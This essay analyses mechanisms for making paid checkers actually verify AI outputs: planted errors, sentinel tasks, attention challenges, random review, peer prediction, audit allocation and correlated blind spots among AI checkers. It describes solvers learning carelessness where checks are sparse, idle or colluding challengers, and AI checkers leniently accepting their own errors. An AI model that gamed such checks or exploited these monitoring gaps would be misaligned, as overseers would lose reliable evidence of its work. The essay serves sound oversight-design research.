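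Even honest reviewers may check less than the payer expects. Poldrack rechecked 10% of the earlier studies surveyed in the paper he reviewed and found only minor errors. The paper's author then had his trainees recheck all of them, and they found more mistakes but also made some new ones, according to The Transmitter. ERROR at least receives a written report that a supervisor evaluates and the authors can answer, whereas a two-dollar check of a customs code might produce only the words "no error found".

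False reports can also do more harm than no reports. A developer who pays $950 for 500 reports of "no error found" in one category would take them as strong evidence that the category was sound, even if nobody had checked the tasks.

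## Making sure a paid challenger really checks

A developer that wants to pay for checking, and not just for reports of it, needs evidence that a challenger can produce only by doing the work. Finding a real error would provide that evidence, but an accurate solver rarely makes one. The developer can plant errors for challengers to find, or ask for a result that nobody can know without repeating the task. It can also send some unchallenged outputs to the judge, or compare different challengers' reports.

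### Forced errors

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes Truebit, a market for computation that runs on the Ethereum blockchain. Paying challengers a fee wouldn't show that they had checked anything, and people who expected no errors wouldn't check for a bounty alone. Truebit therefore offers a bounty and makes sure there are errors to find. In about one task in a thousand, it requires the solver to submit a wrong answer, and a challenger who catches it wins a jackpot.

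This works only if challengers can't tell which tasks have forced errors. A round goes as follows.

1. The solver picks a secret random number and publishes its hash, a fingerprint that commits the solver to the number without revealing it.
2. The solver prepares a right answer and a wrong one, and publishes hashes of both.
3. The blockchain produces its next block, whose hash nobody could have predicted. That hash and the secret number together determine whether the solver must submit the wrong answer.
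4. The solver submits one of its two answers, and challengers have until a deadline to dispute it.
5. The solver reveals the secret number. If the error was forced, the challenger collects the jackpot and the buyer receives the right answer.

The solver can't volunteer only for tasks with jackpots, because it commits to its answers before it learns whether an error is required. Challengers don't see the secret number until they have decided whether to object.

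The jackpot has to cover the cost of all the checks that find nothing. If a check costs $2 and one task in a thousand has a forced error, the jackpot must be at least $2,000. A $2,000 jackpot costs $2 per check on average, however common natural errors are, because it pays out only for forced errors. The cost of a $2,000 bounty for natural errors would rise as those errors became more common.

In practice, Truebit would need much more money than this. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that buyers would have to pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation. Several challengers may check the same task, and people may want extra pay because the rewards are irregular. Each additional challenge also at least halves the jackpot payment to every challenger, so that nobody gains by challenging under several names.

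An attacker could exploit the halving rule by finding one forced error and challenging it a hundred times, which reduces everybody's jackpot to almost nothing. Honest challengers may then leave, and the attacker can submit a false answer that nobody checks. Teutsch and Reitwießner's defence is for honest challengers to keep picking tasks at random. If there are five of them per task on average, a false answer has less than a 1% chance of going unchecked. But this assumes that honest challengers still expect to win jackpots.

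A solver could also publish its secret number early. Challengers would then know that no jackpot was available and would have no reason to check. Under a later addition to the design, a solver who does this loses its deposit, half of which goes to whoever reported the leak, and another solver takes over the task. That makes leaks expensive, but a challenger who knows that an output contains no forced error still has no reason to check it.

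An AI developer can do this more simply by replacing the solver's answer with a wrong one before challengers see it. The solver doesn't have to know. But challengers have to trust the developer, who could avoid paying bounties by promising planted errors and then planting none. The developer could publish a hash of its list of planted errors in advance and the list itself afterwards, so challengers could check that it kept its promise.

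### Sentinel tasks

Yin and colleagues use the same idea for people who review an AI assistant's suggestions. They call a task with a deliberately wrong suggestion a sentinel. Each task is a sentinel with probability ρ, and a reviewer who corrects one receives a bonus b. According to their Theorem 4.1, the reviewer chooses the level of effort e at which

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here μ(b) is what the bonus is worth to the reviewer, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is what that extra effort costs. The assistant's error rate doesn't appear, so the reviewer works just as hard when the assistant is almost perfect. The reviewer chooses e = ρb in the simplest case, where the chance of catching an error equals e, effort costs e²/2, and the reviewer is indifferent to risk.

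In the customs example, suppose the developer plants errors in 2% of the items it sends to challengers and pays the usual $100 bounty for any error, planted or not. A challenger who believes that 0.1% of the other outputs are wrong expects a check to earn

(2% × $100) + (98% × 0.1% × $100) ≈ $2.10

which is just enough to cover the $2 cost. Mamageishvili and Felten point out that a rollup's challengers would always check if false claims were common enough, but that no rational solver would keep posting claims that lose it money. The designer of the system could post them instead. The rate they require is the one at which challengers break even, which is 2% in the customs example. With planted errors at that rate, the solver can keep improving without putting challengers out of work.

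At the true error rate of 5%, this costs the developer $2 per item in bounties for planted errors and $4.90 for real ones. The $6.90 total is the same as with the $1.90 fee and $100 bounty, but a challenger can no longer collect part of it without checking. The developer gets slightly less for its money, because one item in fifty isn't a real output.

The ten-cent margin is so small that a challenger who overlooks one error in ten expects only $1.89 and won't bother to check. To widen it, the developer could plant more errors or pay more for each. For a challenger who is indifferent to risk, planting errors in 0.1% of items and paying $2,000 for each is worth as much as planting them in 2% and paying $100. Rarer planted errors waste less of the challengers' time, but they make it harder to tell who is checking. At the 2% rate, a challenger who has handled 500 items has been given about ten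 planted errors, and one who caught none was almost certainly not checking. At the 0.1% rate, there is a 61% chance that the challenger hasn't been given any.

The developer also has to charge challengers for wrong accusations. Otherwise, a challenger could call every item wrong and collect every bounty without checking anything. A charge of $2.15 makes blind accusations unprofitable if 0.1% of the real outputs are wrong, but the charge has to rise to about $7.41 if 5% are wrong.

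Yin and colleagues used simulations to test their method, which also chooses which items people should label. In one simulation, which estimated how many people approved of the presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 US election, the method needed about 80% less money than the alternatives to reach the same precision. In a second, with data on proteins, it needed about 70% less. It also beat the alternatives when the simulated reviewers valued bonuses at only a quarter to three quarters of what the designer had assumed.

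But every reviewer in these tests was simulated and caught errors at a rate set by the model. The savings are therefore what an employer could expect if people behaved as the theory says. The tests can't show whether real reviewers would look harder, or whether people who find planted errors also find natural ones.

### Planted errors that challengers can recognise

Yin and colleagues also consider reviewers who can partly recognise sentinels. The theorem still holds if we replace ρ with the reviewer's own estimate, after a first glance, of the chance that the task is a sentinel. If sentinels are obvious, that estimate is zero for every ordinary task, and the reviewer puts no effort into checking those tasks.

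Suppose customs challengers can spot half of the planted errors at a glance. They report those, and know that only about 1% of the remaining items are planted. Checking one of the remaining items is then worth about $1.11, so they stop. The developer sees them catch half of the planted errors and may conclude that they also catch half of the real ones, though they haven't checked any ordinary outputs.

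The most convincing planted errors are the AI's own past mistakes, but an obscure category may have none recorded because nobody has looked for them. The developer then has to invent some, for example by giving an antique violin the code for a modern one. To pay a challenger for objecting, the developer only has to be sure that the planted code is wrong, which is easier than establishing the right one. Yin and colleagues' reviewers have to supply the correction, so their employer also needs to know the right answer.

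Planted errors have to be the right size. Yin and colleagues warn that when the task is to estimate a value, a careful reviewer may reasonably accept a small change, while a large one is obvious. They are less worried about tasks such as proofreading, where most of the work is reading the text closely. Even if planted errors are somewhat easier to fix than natural ones, reviewers still have to read everything to find them.

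Landis raises two practical objections to deliberate mistakes on rollups. Probably only the organisation behind the rollup would make them, so challengers might check only the claims its computers post. Somebody would also have to pay for the deposits lost on those mistakes. The customs developer avoids the first problem by mixing planted errors with everything else, but it still has to pay the bounties.

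It must also keep the planted errors away from importers, who would otherwise pay the wrong duty, so challengers would have to work from a separate copy of the outputs. If they could also see the codes importers received, they could find every planted error by comparing the two. Planting errors is easier during training, when nobody relies on the outputs, as long as the developer doesn't penalise the solver for the planted errors.

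### Rare errors are easy to miss

Even challengers who are trying may miss errors because they see so few. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to search images of assorted objects for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

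Even if the developer planted errors in 2% of items, errors would therefore still be rare enough for people to miss many. A customs challenger who missed 30% of them would expect to earn only $1.47 per check. The developer would have to plant errors in about 2.8% of items to make checking worthwhile again, and the challenger would presumably still miss many of the real errors.

In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, and most failed. A short practice session helped when targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right. The benefit lasted into later periods with rare targets and no feedback. A developer could give challengers similar practice batches now and then, but would still need to plant errors in ordinary work, because practice gives challengers no financial reason to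 keep checking afterwards.

For years, airports have used software called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then shows screeners whether they caught them. Supervisors can see how many of these each screener catches. It is much harder to find out whether the practice helps screeners find real weapons, because real weapons are rare and security agencies keep most test results secret. ABC News reported one discouraging result in 2015, when undercover testers had carried banned items through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although projected threats had been in use there for years. The tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers, so they are weak evidence about X-ray screening in particular.

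Looking up a customs code is slower and more deliberate than scanning a picture, so the effect may be weaker there. Even so, a challenger who catches 90% of planted errors may not catch 90% of natural ones. To find out, the developer needs the judge to examine a sample of the outputs the challenger passed.

### Results that only a real check reveals

A developer doesn't need to plant errors if a proper check produces a result the challenger couldn't otherwise know. Mamageishvili and Felten describe such a scheme for rollups, called an attention challenge.

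The solver computes its result but keeps it hidden. It publishes the input and a random value. Each challenger can combine the random value with a private key to get a number that only the solver and that challenger can compute. The challenger repeats the computation and hashes the result with this shared number. If the hash falls below a set threshold, the challenger must post a short message, and otherwise must stay silent. The solver reveals its result only after the deadline for posting. It can then expose any challenger who wrongly posted or stayed silent, and it receives half of the deposit that challenger loses.

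A challenger who hasn't done the computation can't tell whether to post. Let s be the chance that posting is required, w the payment for posting correctly, k the cost of posting and L the deposit. A challenger who checks earns s(w − k) − C on average, where C is again the cost of a check. One who does nothing loses sL. Checking is therefore better when

s > C / (w − k + L)

If a check costs $2, posting costs ten cents, and the payment and deposit are each $100, s has to be just over 1%. But the average payment would then be only about half the cost of a check, so nobody would sign up. To attract challengers, s has to be about 2%, or slightly more to make up for the interest they lose on their deposits. The solver's error rate doesn't affect either minimum.

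Because deposits have this cost, Mamageishvili and Felten calculate that the cheapest design has no deposit and makes very large payments very rarely. They seem to overlook a challenger who posts every time without checking. Without a deposit, that challenger would make about $1.90 per item in this example, and a deposit of about $2 would remove that incentive.

In *Proof of Diligence*, Sheng, Rana and colleagues built a similar system and ran it on a test version of Ethereum, with ten operators watching two rollups. Each operator, called a watchtower, re-executes a batch of transactions and makes a fingerprint of every intermediate step. It then combines the fingerprint with its own secret key to get a number between 0 and 1. If the number is low enough, the watchtower wins a reward and publishes the number as proof that it did the work. Other watchtowers can verify the proof and earn a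 reward for exposing a false one.

The secret key stops watchtowers from copying each other's proofs. But the fingerprint is the same for everybody, so one watchtower could do the work and share the fingerprint with the rest. Sheng and colleagues show that if watchtowers act independently, the only equilibrium is for all of them to check, but if they can cooperate, the equilibrium tends to favour sharing. They therefore add a reward for members who secretly report a sharing arrangement, and argue that the fear of being reported would stop watchtowers from forming one.

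These schemes suit computation because everyone who runs the same program correctly gets exactly the same result, and that result is very hard to guess. But two careful customs brokers may judge an unusual item differently, and the scheme would then penalise one of them for an honest opinion. Judgements are also easy to guess. If the developer hid the solver's code and asked challengers for their own, a challenger could ask a cheap AI model and would probably get the same code most of the time. If the developer asked only whether the solver was right, a challenger who always answered "yes" would be correct for 95% of outputs.

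A challenger could write an explanation to show that they checked, but a language model can write one without checking anything, and somebody has to read it. Landis suggests hiding rewards, or "Easter eggs", that a proper search would find even if the solver had been honest. For customs codes, the developer could put a password deep in a shipment's documents. Finding it would show that the challenger had opened the file or run a program that searches for passwords, but not that they had thought about the customs code.

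A developer that runs AI models as its challengers already knows that they processed each output. It therefore needs less proof of diligence, but it still has to find out whether the models would recognise an error.

### Random review

Agarwal and colleagues propose a random review in which the solver answers or declines, and the auditor flags the answer or lets it pass. The judge examines every flagged answer and a random share ρ of the others. The random draw happens after the auditor decides, and neither model sees it. An answer that reaches the judge falls into one of four groups.

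| | Judge finds it wrong | Judge finds it right |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor flagged it | Catch | Unsuccessful flag |
| Auditor let it pass | Miss exposed by random review | Confirmed pass |

If an error the auditor missed is exposed, both models' rewards can fall, so staying silent isn't always safe for the auditor. Agarwal and colleagues warn against recording an answer as correct when the judge never sees it, since that answer has no verdict.

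The verdicts can also be used to estimate how common errors are, but only if the developer corrects for the way answers reach the judge. Suppose the auditor flags 1,000 of the month's 50,000 customs codes, and 700 of them are wrong. The judge also reviews 2% of the other 49,000, or 980, and finds 36 errors. About 37% of the answers that the judge saw were wrong, but this group contains far too many suspicious ones. Each error among the unflagged answers stands for 50, because the judge looked at one in fifty. The estimated total is therefore

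700 + (36 × 50) = 2,500

or 5% of all outputs. A lower review rate makes such an estimate less reliable, because each error the judge happens to find counts for more. Here, chance alone could easily move the total by 600 either way.

Random review puts pressure on the solver even if the auditor does nothing. Agarwal and colleagues calculate the solver's advantage from being careful as

(1 − 2ε)(R − P)(m × t − n × f) − G

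As in the deterrence condition, R − P is the gap between reward and penalty, and G is the gain from a careless answer. A wrong answer reaches the judge with probability m and a right one with probability n. The judge condemns wrong answers with probability t and right ones with probability f, and ε is the chance that a careful answer is wrong or a careless one is right.

Suppose the judge is perfect, ε is zero and the auditor never flags anything. In the customs example, the solver's advantage from being careful is then 20ρ − 1, which is positive if the judge reviews more than 5% of answers, the same rate as in the original deterrence condition. At 2%, training still favours carelessness. But if the auditor flags half of the wrong answers, the advantage at a 2% review rate is 9.2, nearly all of it due to the auditor.

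A bad auditor can undo this. If the judge errs 10% of the time each way, and right answers reach the judge more than nine times as often as wrong ones, the verdicts penalize care more often than carelessness. Only a very bad auditor would produce that ratio, but Agarwal and colleagues caution that all of these rates can change as the models learn. They describe the protocol but do not test it.

Landis finds that random checks of a rollup would have to be almost constant. If a false claim would bring in 24 times the solver's deposit, the checks would have to cover more than 96% of claims. AI training needs far fewer checks because the developer can make the penalty large compared with the gain from carelessness.

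Random review does much less to keep challengers working once errors are rare. A challenger who skips a check is caught only if the output is wrong and the judge reviews it. If 0.1% of outputs are wrong and the judge reviews 5%, that happens once in 20,000 skipped checks. A check costs $2 and the $100 bounty is worth ten cents per check, so the penalty for being caught would have to be $38,000 to make up the other $1.90. If only 0.01% of outputs were wrong, it would have to be about $400,000. An AI auditor can be given a penalty that large because no money has to change hands, but a few enormous penalties can dominate training, as they seem to have done in Wang and colleagues' experiment with rare audits.

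Planted errors are much better than random review at exposing idle challengers. If the developer plants errors in 2% of items, a challenger who skips the check misses one every fifty items on average, which is 400 times as often as random review would expose them. The developer already knows the planted answer is wrong, so it doesn't need the judge to detect the miss. But planted errors put no direct pressure on the solver and don't show how many natural errors challengers miss, so a developer has good reason to use random review as well.

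### Comparing challengers' reports

Judges are expensive, and some blockchains have no judge whom everyone trusts. Zhao and colleagues therefore pay challengers according to how their reports compare with each other, a method called peer prediction. Rewarding agreement alone would also reward challengers who don't check, so the scheme plants recognisable objects, called flags, at a known rate. A challenger who does the work then sometimes has something other than "no error" to report.

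Suppose two customs challengers check the same items, 2% of which contain planted errors. For simplicity, assume that both would find every planted error and that there are no other errors. The developer could pay each challenger as follows.

| Challenger's own report | Other reports "no error" | Other reports "error" |
|---|---|---|
| "No error" | +$3 | −$200 |
| "Error" | −$2 | +$3 |

If both check, they always agree, and each makes $1 per item after the $2 cost of checking. If only one checks, the other loses an average of $1.06 per item by always reporting "no error", or $1.90 by always reporting "error". The payments depend only on the two reports, so the payer doesn't need to know which items contain planted errors.

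Zhao and colleagues find suitable payments by linear programming, which here means choosing numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities. The inequalities require that a challenger profits from checking honestly and loses money by idling or misreporting. They prove that such payments exist for two challengers if, among other conditions, a challenger who checks never mistakes honest work for cheating. That condition is reasonable for many computations but less so for customs codes. With more than two challengers, each receives the average of the payments they would get when paired with each of the others.

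The guarantees assume that all, or nearly all, of the other challengers are honest. In the customs example, two challengers who both report "no error" every time would each make $3 per item without checking anything. If one of them started checking, that challenger's profit would fall to about 90 cents per item. Never checking is therefore also an equilibrium, and it pays about three times as much as honest work.

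A developer who knows where the planted errors are can prevent this by also comparing each report with its own list, which catches two challengers who both pass a planted error. But a developer with such a list can simply pay challengers for the planted errors they find. Peer prediction is more useful in a system without a trusted operator, or for getting some evidence about outputs the judge will never see.

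Agreement between challengers is weaker evidence when they use similar AI models. Two people who give every customs code to the same model will file identical reports without talking to each other. They will also miss the same natural errors, and if the model is good at finding planted errors, they will pass that test too. Neither comparing their reports nor planting errors would reveal the problem, so the developer would have to rely on the judge's random reviews.

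## How many checks each kind of task needs

The developer still has to decide how to distribute the paid checks. The deterrence condition requires challengers to check more than 5% of the customs codes, or just over 2,500 of the month's 50,000. Checking five outputs in each of the 500 categories gives an average check rate of 5%, but so does checking half of the outputs in the 50 best-known categories and none in the other 450.

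At a check rate of c, a careful answer earns 20c − 1 more units of reward than a careless one. This difference is 9 units in the 50 well-known categories, so training strongly favours care there, but −1 in the other 450, where training favours carelessness. A solver would respond to the average across categories only if it treated them all alike. One that can tell a mobile phone from an antique violin can learn to be careful with phones and careless with violins.

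Adversarial coverage is the share of task categories checked by someone who is rewarded for finding errors. If challengers check 50 of 500 categories, coverage is 10%. A developer also needs to know how often challengers check each category, because even one check a month in each would give 100% coverage.

The solver may also learn finer distinctions than the developer's categories. If challengers who review musical instruments always pick new ones, the solver could still become careless about antiques. Choosing outputs at random within each category prevents this by giving every output in the category the same chance of being checked. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a system for managing long-running AI agents, randomises its audits for a similar reason, and treats an audit that the agent can predict as no audit. The rates don't have to be secret. *Audit Games* (2013)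 models inspections such as a hospital's review of who has opened patient records. The inspector commits to a policy and the adversary responds to it, on the principle that a good audit policy should still work when everyone knows it.

### What five checks can find

A floor is a minimum check rate that applies in every category. With a 5% floor, every month challengers check five of the 100 outputs in each customs category. If 5% of the outputs are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 checks.

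| True error rate in the category | Chance that five checks find an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Average errors found by five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 76% | 11 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 97% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 5 |

Within a month or so, a floor will therefore expose a category that has gone badly wrong, but it is poor at finding scattered errors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for testing whether people still understand research that AI has done for them, assumes a fairly high failure rate. If a quarter of audits would reveal a failure, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits.

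Finding no errors in five checks is very weak evidence that a category is sound. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports how often an AI agent did damage in repeated runs of office tasks. Eight runs without damage were compatible with a damage rate of up to 37%, and sixteen with up to 21%. By the same calculation, five correct customs codes are compatible with an error rate of up to 52%.

Making 59 checks in every category would mean checking 59% of all outputs. The developer could instead wait a year for five checks a month to add up to 60. But if the developer retrains the solver during that year, the 60 checks will cover more than one version of it. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which develops statistical methods for auditing AI agents, limits its guarantees to one unchanging agent. It also notes that ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable if someone recalculates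 them after each new batch and stops when the result looks decisive. A developer who reviews the running totals every month therefore needs a method designed for repeated looks.

A fixed number of checks also becomes less useful as the output grows. In experiments with sets of claims already labelled true or false, *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) found that partial checking was least informative when a large set was mostly correct and contained a few hidden errors. It suggests increasing the number of checks along with the number of claims, which a percentage floor does automatically. But the same percentage gives very small categories almost no checks. A category with ten outputs a month would get one check every two months.

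### Learning from a few penalties

At an error rate of 5%, five checks a month in each category lead to an average of one penalised answer per category every four months. A solver can't learn much about antique violins from three penalties a year. If it needed 20 penalties to change how it handles a category, the change would take almost seven years.

Training in any one category therefore depends on what the solver learns from the others. Challengers would find about 125 errors a month across all 500 categories, which is a more useful training signal if a penalty for a wrong bicycle code also makes the solver more careful with violins.

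Whether penalties in one category reduce errors in others probably depends on why the solver makes mistakes. If it guesses codes from an item's name instead of reading the shipment's documents, that shortcut causes errors in every category, and a penalty in one could weaken it in all of them. But if the solver wrongly treats antique violins as modern ones, penalties for bicycles give it no information that would correct the mistake.

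The way checks are spread across tasks also affects what the solver learns. Under a uniform random floor, nothing about a task predicts whether an error in it will be penalized, so training gives the solver no incentive to be careful only on certain tasks. If challengers check only well-known categories, the solver can learn that carelessness is safe in the others. This argument is based on how training works and still needs testing on rare kinds of task.

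A floor also produces more penalties as a category's error rate rises. If every answer in a category were wrong, five checks a month would lead to five penalties, twenty times as many as at a 5% error rate. So a floor is probably better at keeping carelessness from becoming widespread in a category than at removing the last few errors.

For a few important categories, the developer could speed up learning by running old shipments through the solver during training and checking the extra answers. At a 5% error rate, producing 20 penalties in one category would take about 400 checks, so doing this for all 500 categories would take about 200,000.

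AI agents may not learn to behave well in training, even when checks make good behaviour the most rewarding policy. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies teams of AI agents that share a reward for completed tasks, including unsafe ones. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it, but the team then loses the reward. An auditor inspects agents at random and penalises those that witnessed an unsafe task and didn't report it.

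Suppose each task has k witnesses, all of which stay silent with the same probability p and decide independently. If B is the total reward for the unsafe tasks and D is the total expected fine when every agent is silent, the team's expected reward is

Bp^k − Dp

Universal silence earns B − D and universal reporting earns zero, so reporting is better whenever D is greater than B. But training changes p in small steps. The slope at universal silence is kB − D, so a small step toward reporting lowers the reward unless D is greater than kB. With four witnesses per task, the expected fines needed to move training away from silence are four times those needed to make reporting the better policy.

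In their experiments, a network shared by the whole team failed in all 48 runs to learn to report unsafe tasks reliably while still completing safe ones. When the agents acted on a single shared decision, all 48 runs succeeded with the same audit budget. A customs solver answers alone, so it doesn't face this obstacle. Still, a developer retraining a solver that is already careless shouldn't assume that just meeting the deterrence condition will be enough.

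### Choosing where to check

In *TAO*, the random audits act as a floor beneath the voluntary challenges. If audits paid for by user fees cover a share φ of results, challenges cover a further share φ_ch, and a check misses a share ε of errors, a cheating solver's chance of being caught is

(φ + φ_ch)(1 − ε)

With ε at 0.1%, a 5% chance of detection requires a combined rate of 5.005%. *TAO* uses a single voluntary rate, which could mislead a developer whose tasks differ in how much attention they attract. Suppose volunteers check 15% of outputs in 100 well-known customs categories and none in the other 400, an average of 3%. Adding a 2% floor raises the average to 5%, but the 400 obscure categories are still checked at only 2%, so carelessness is still profitable there. The floor alone has to exceed 5% in those categories.

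A developer who can pay for only 1,500 checks a month could spread them evenly across all 500 categories, but three checks per category would be too few to favour care in any of them. Making six checks in each of 250 categories would favour care in those but leave the other half unchecked. Choosing a different 250 at random every month wouldn't help, because the check rate in each category would again average 3%.

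Some theoretical work supports concentrating a small budget. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), each kind of cheating has a similar deterrence threshold, and the best allocation generally equalises the deterrence gained from the last dollar spent on each kind. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives a policy that spends a sufficiently small budget entirely on one kind of report. An AI developer can also lower the threshold by widening the gap between reward and penalty. Widening it from 20 units to 40 would reduce the required rate to 2.5%, so three checks per category would be enough on average, although the penalties would be larger and rarer.

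Casheekar and Tangirala provide some experimental evidence that it matters how audits are distributed. They compared five ways of allocating the same audit budget in their reporting game. One gave a first group of agents enough audits to make reporting worthwhile whatever the others did. Once that group reported, some unsafe tasks were no longer worth doing, so the remaining groups needed fewer audits. The share of unsafe tasks completed was 42 percentage points lower than under a rule that maximised deterrence for the least-deterred coalition. Under an allocation chosen to spread audits evenly, agents completed 99.98% of unsafe tasks.

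Even the two allocations designed around this sequence rarely stopped nearly all unsafe tasks while still completing at least 90% of legitimate ones. They did so in 22 and 26 of their 192 runs. The benefit also depends on agents sharing tasks. Careful answers about violins don't make careless answers about bicycles less rewarding, so customs checks can't start the same chain of improvements.

A developer may also want more checks where errors do more harm. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using security games to allocate checks. In these games, a defender with too few inspectors to cover every target commits to a random schedule, and an attacker who knows the probabilities picks the target with the highest expected gain. Airport police in Los Angeles and the US Coast Guard have used such games to plan patrols. For AI,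 the targets would be kinds of task. For example, coding errors might be more common than medical errors but less harmful. The paper does not test the framework on AI oversight.

In the customs example, suppose a wrong code costs $1,000 in 50 categories and $50 in the other 450. An attacker who wants to cause as much damage as possible will target the costly categories until

(1 − c) × $1,000 = $50

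which requires a check rate of 95% there, or 4,750 checks. A developer with 4,000 should therefore put all of them into the 50 costly categories. The table compares this with two other rules, assuming that 5% of outputs are wrong everywhere and that each proven error can still be corrected in time.

| Rule | Checks per costly category | Checks per other category | Monthly damage prevented by corrections | Categories where training favours care |
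|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform floor | 8 | 8 | $29,000 | 500 |
| By harm alone | 80 | 0 | $200,000 | 50 |
| Floor of six, the rest by harm | 26 | 6 | $71,750 | 500 |

Allocating checks by harm alone corrects the most damage but gives the solver no reason to be careful in 450 categories. A solver trained on reward becomes careless wherever that increases its reward, regardless of how much damage the errors do. Six checks in a category are enough to remove that incentive, so the other 74 in each high-harm category are useful only for corrections and measurement. If the developer fears that the solver might deliberately place errors where they would do the most damage, the security game is a better guide to allocating checks.

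Adaptive targeting moves checks toward categories where earlier checks suggest a problem. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* sets a minimum rate and distributes additional checks in proportion to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the estimated probability of a "yes" on a yes-or-no result. This quantity measures how uncertain the result is. A customs category with an estimated error rate of 5% would get about seven times as many of these additional checks as one with an estimate of 0.1%. The minimum rate allows the developer to find out if that low estimate is wrong.

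In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, the adaptive rule brought only a modest gain. Uniform auditing gave an estimate whose variance was 7.7% higher than under the best possible allocation. The adaptive rule was almost no better after 20,000 episodes, at 7.6%, but reached 1.8% after 500,000. Targeting makes more sense when the aim is to find harmful failures, as *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) argues, while spreading tests out can be better for estimating average accuracy.

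An adaptive rule could easily misdirect checks if it relied on the first month's customs results. If every category had a 5% error rate, five checks in each would find errors in about 113 categories and none in the other 387. That difference would be due to chance, and moving all the checks to the 113 would remove deterrence from the rest. If 25 categories were entirely wrong and the others perfect, the same checks would identify all 25 in the first month. Adaptive targeting is therefore most useful when errors are concentrated, but it needs a minimum level of checking in every category in either case. As another safeguard, *BRA-Audit* (2026), a scheduler for teams of AI agents, gives priority to agents that have gone many rounds without an audit.

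### Random and targeted checks in practice

Field experiments with people offer some support for both approaches. In a 2007 study of more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, the economist Benjamin Olken found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. This shows that audits can deter, but an increase to 100% is weak evidence of what a 5% floor would do.

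Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported less encouraging results in 2018 from industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants randomly assigned extra inspections were more than twice as likely to be inspected, but their compliance with pollution standards barely improved. Inspections the regulator chose itself were more valuable because officials could direct them at the worst polluters.

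The Gujarat regulator had information about which plants to suspect, but a developer usually lacks such information for obscure tasks. The regulator also reserved costly penalties mainly for extreme violations, so plants had little to fear from many of the extra inspections. In AI training, every proven error can bring a penalty. Both differences make random checks look more promising for AI than they were in Gujarat, at least until the developer has enough results to target checks well.

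In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested light audits on language-model agents. A trader agent built on GPT-4.1 proposed trades and made up to four checkable claims about each one, such as whether the risk was within limits. A second agent, acting as risk manager, audited 30% of the proposals. When each audit covered one randomly chosen claim, 0.6% of approved trades broke the rules. The figure was 1.2% with two claims per audit and 1.0% with all four. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the prospect of a spot check on one claim can discipline the trader's whole report.

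Their results don't show that the audits deterred anything. In the main experiment, fewer than 1% of approved trades broke the rules even without audits. The one-claim audits never found a problem, so in practice they posed no risk of a penalty to the trader. The four-claim audits found a problem 26% of the time. Each interaction was also a separate episode, so the trader couldn't learn from a penalty.

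### Challengers that share the solver's blind spots

A check deters errors only if the challenger can recognise them. If challengers check a share c of outputs and catch a share t of the errors they see, they catch c × t of all errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models to check answers to questions about medical images, and the models accepted 71% of the wrong ones. At that rate, a 5% floor would deter errors only as much as a 1.45% floor with challengers who catch every error they see, and the developer would need to check about 17% of outputs to restore the full effect.

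The models were worst at checking their own answers. After adjusting for how lenient each model generally was and how convincing its errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the checker had produced it. Hiding the wrong answer from the model and having it try the question again didn't solve the problem, because it repeated the error, or gave a compatible one, 79% of the time. These were fairly small models working on images, so the figures may not apply to customs codes. Even so, a developer shouldn't count a solver's review of its own work as an ordinary check.

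Using another company's model may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when their designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

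Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion about 130 models. They measured similarity as

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance figure takes each model's accuracy into account, because two very accurate models will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models judging written answers also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after controlling for accuracy. The similarity measurements came from multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so they are only indirect evidence about how well current models check open-ended work.

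Shared mistakes limit how much a developer gains by adding challengers. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), n auditors whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number are worth only two. Suppose two customs challengers each miss half of the errors. If their misses are independent, both overlook the same error 25% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 37.5%.

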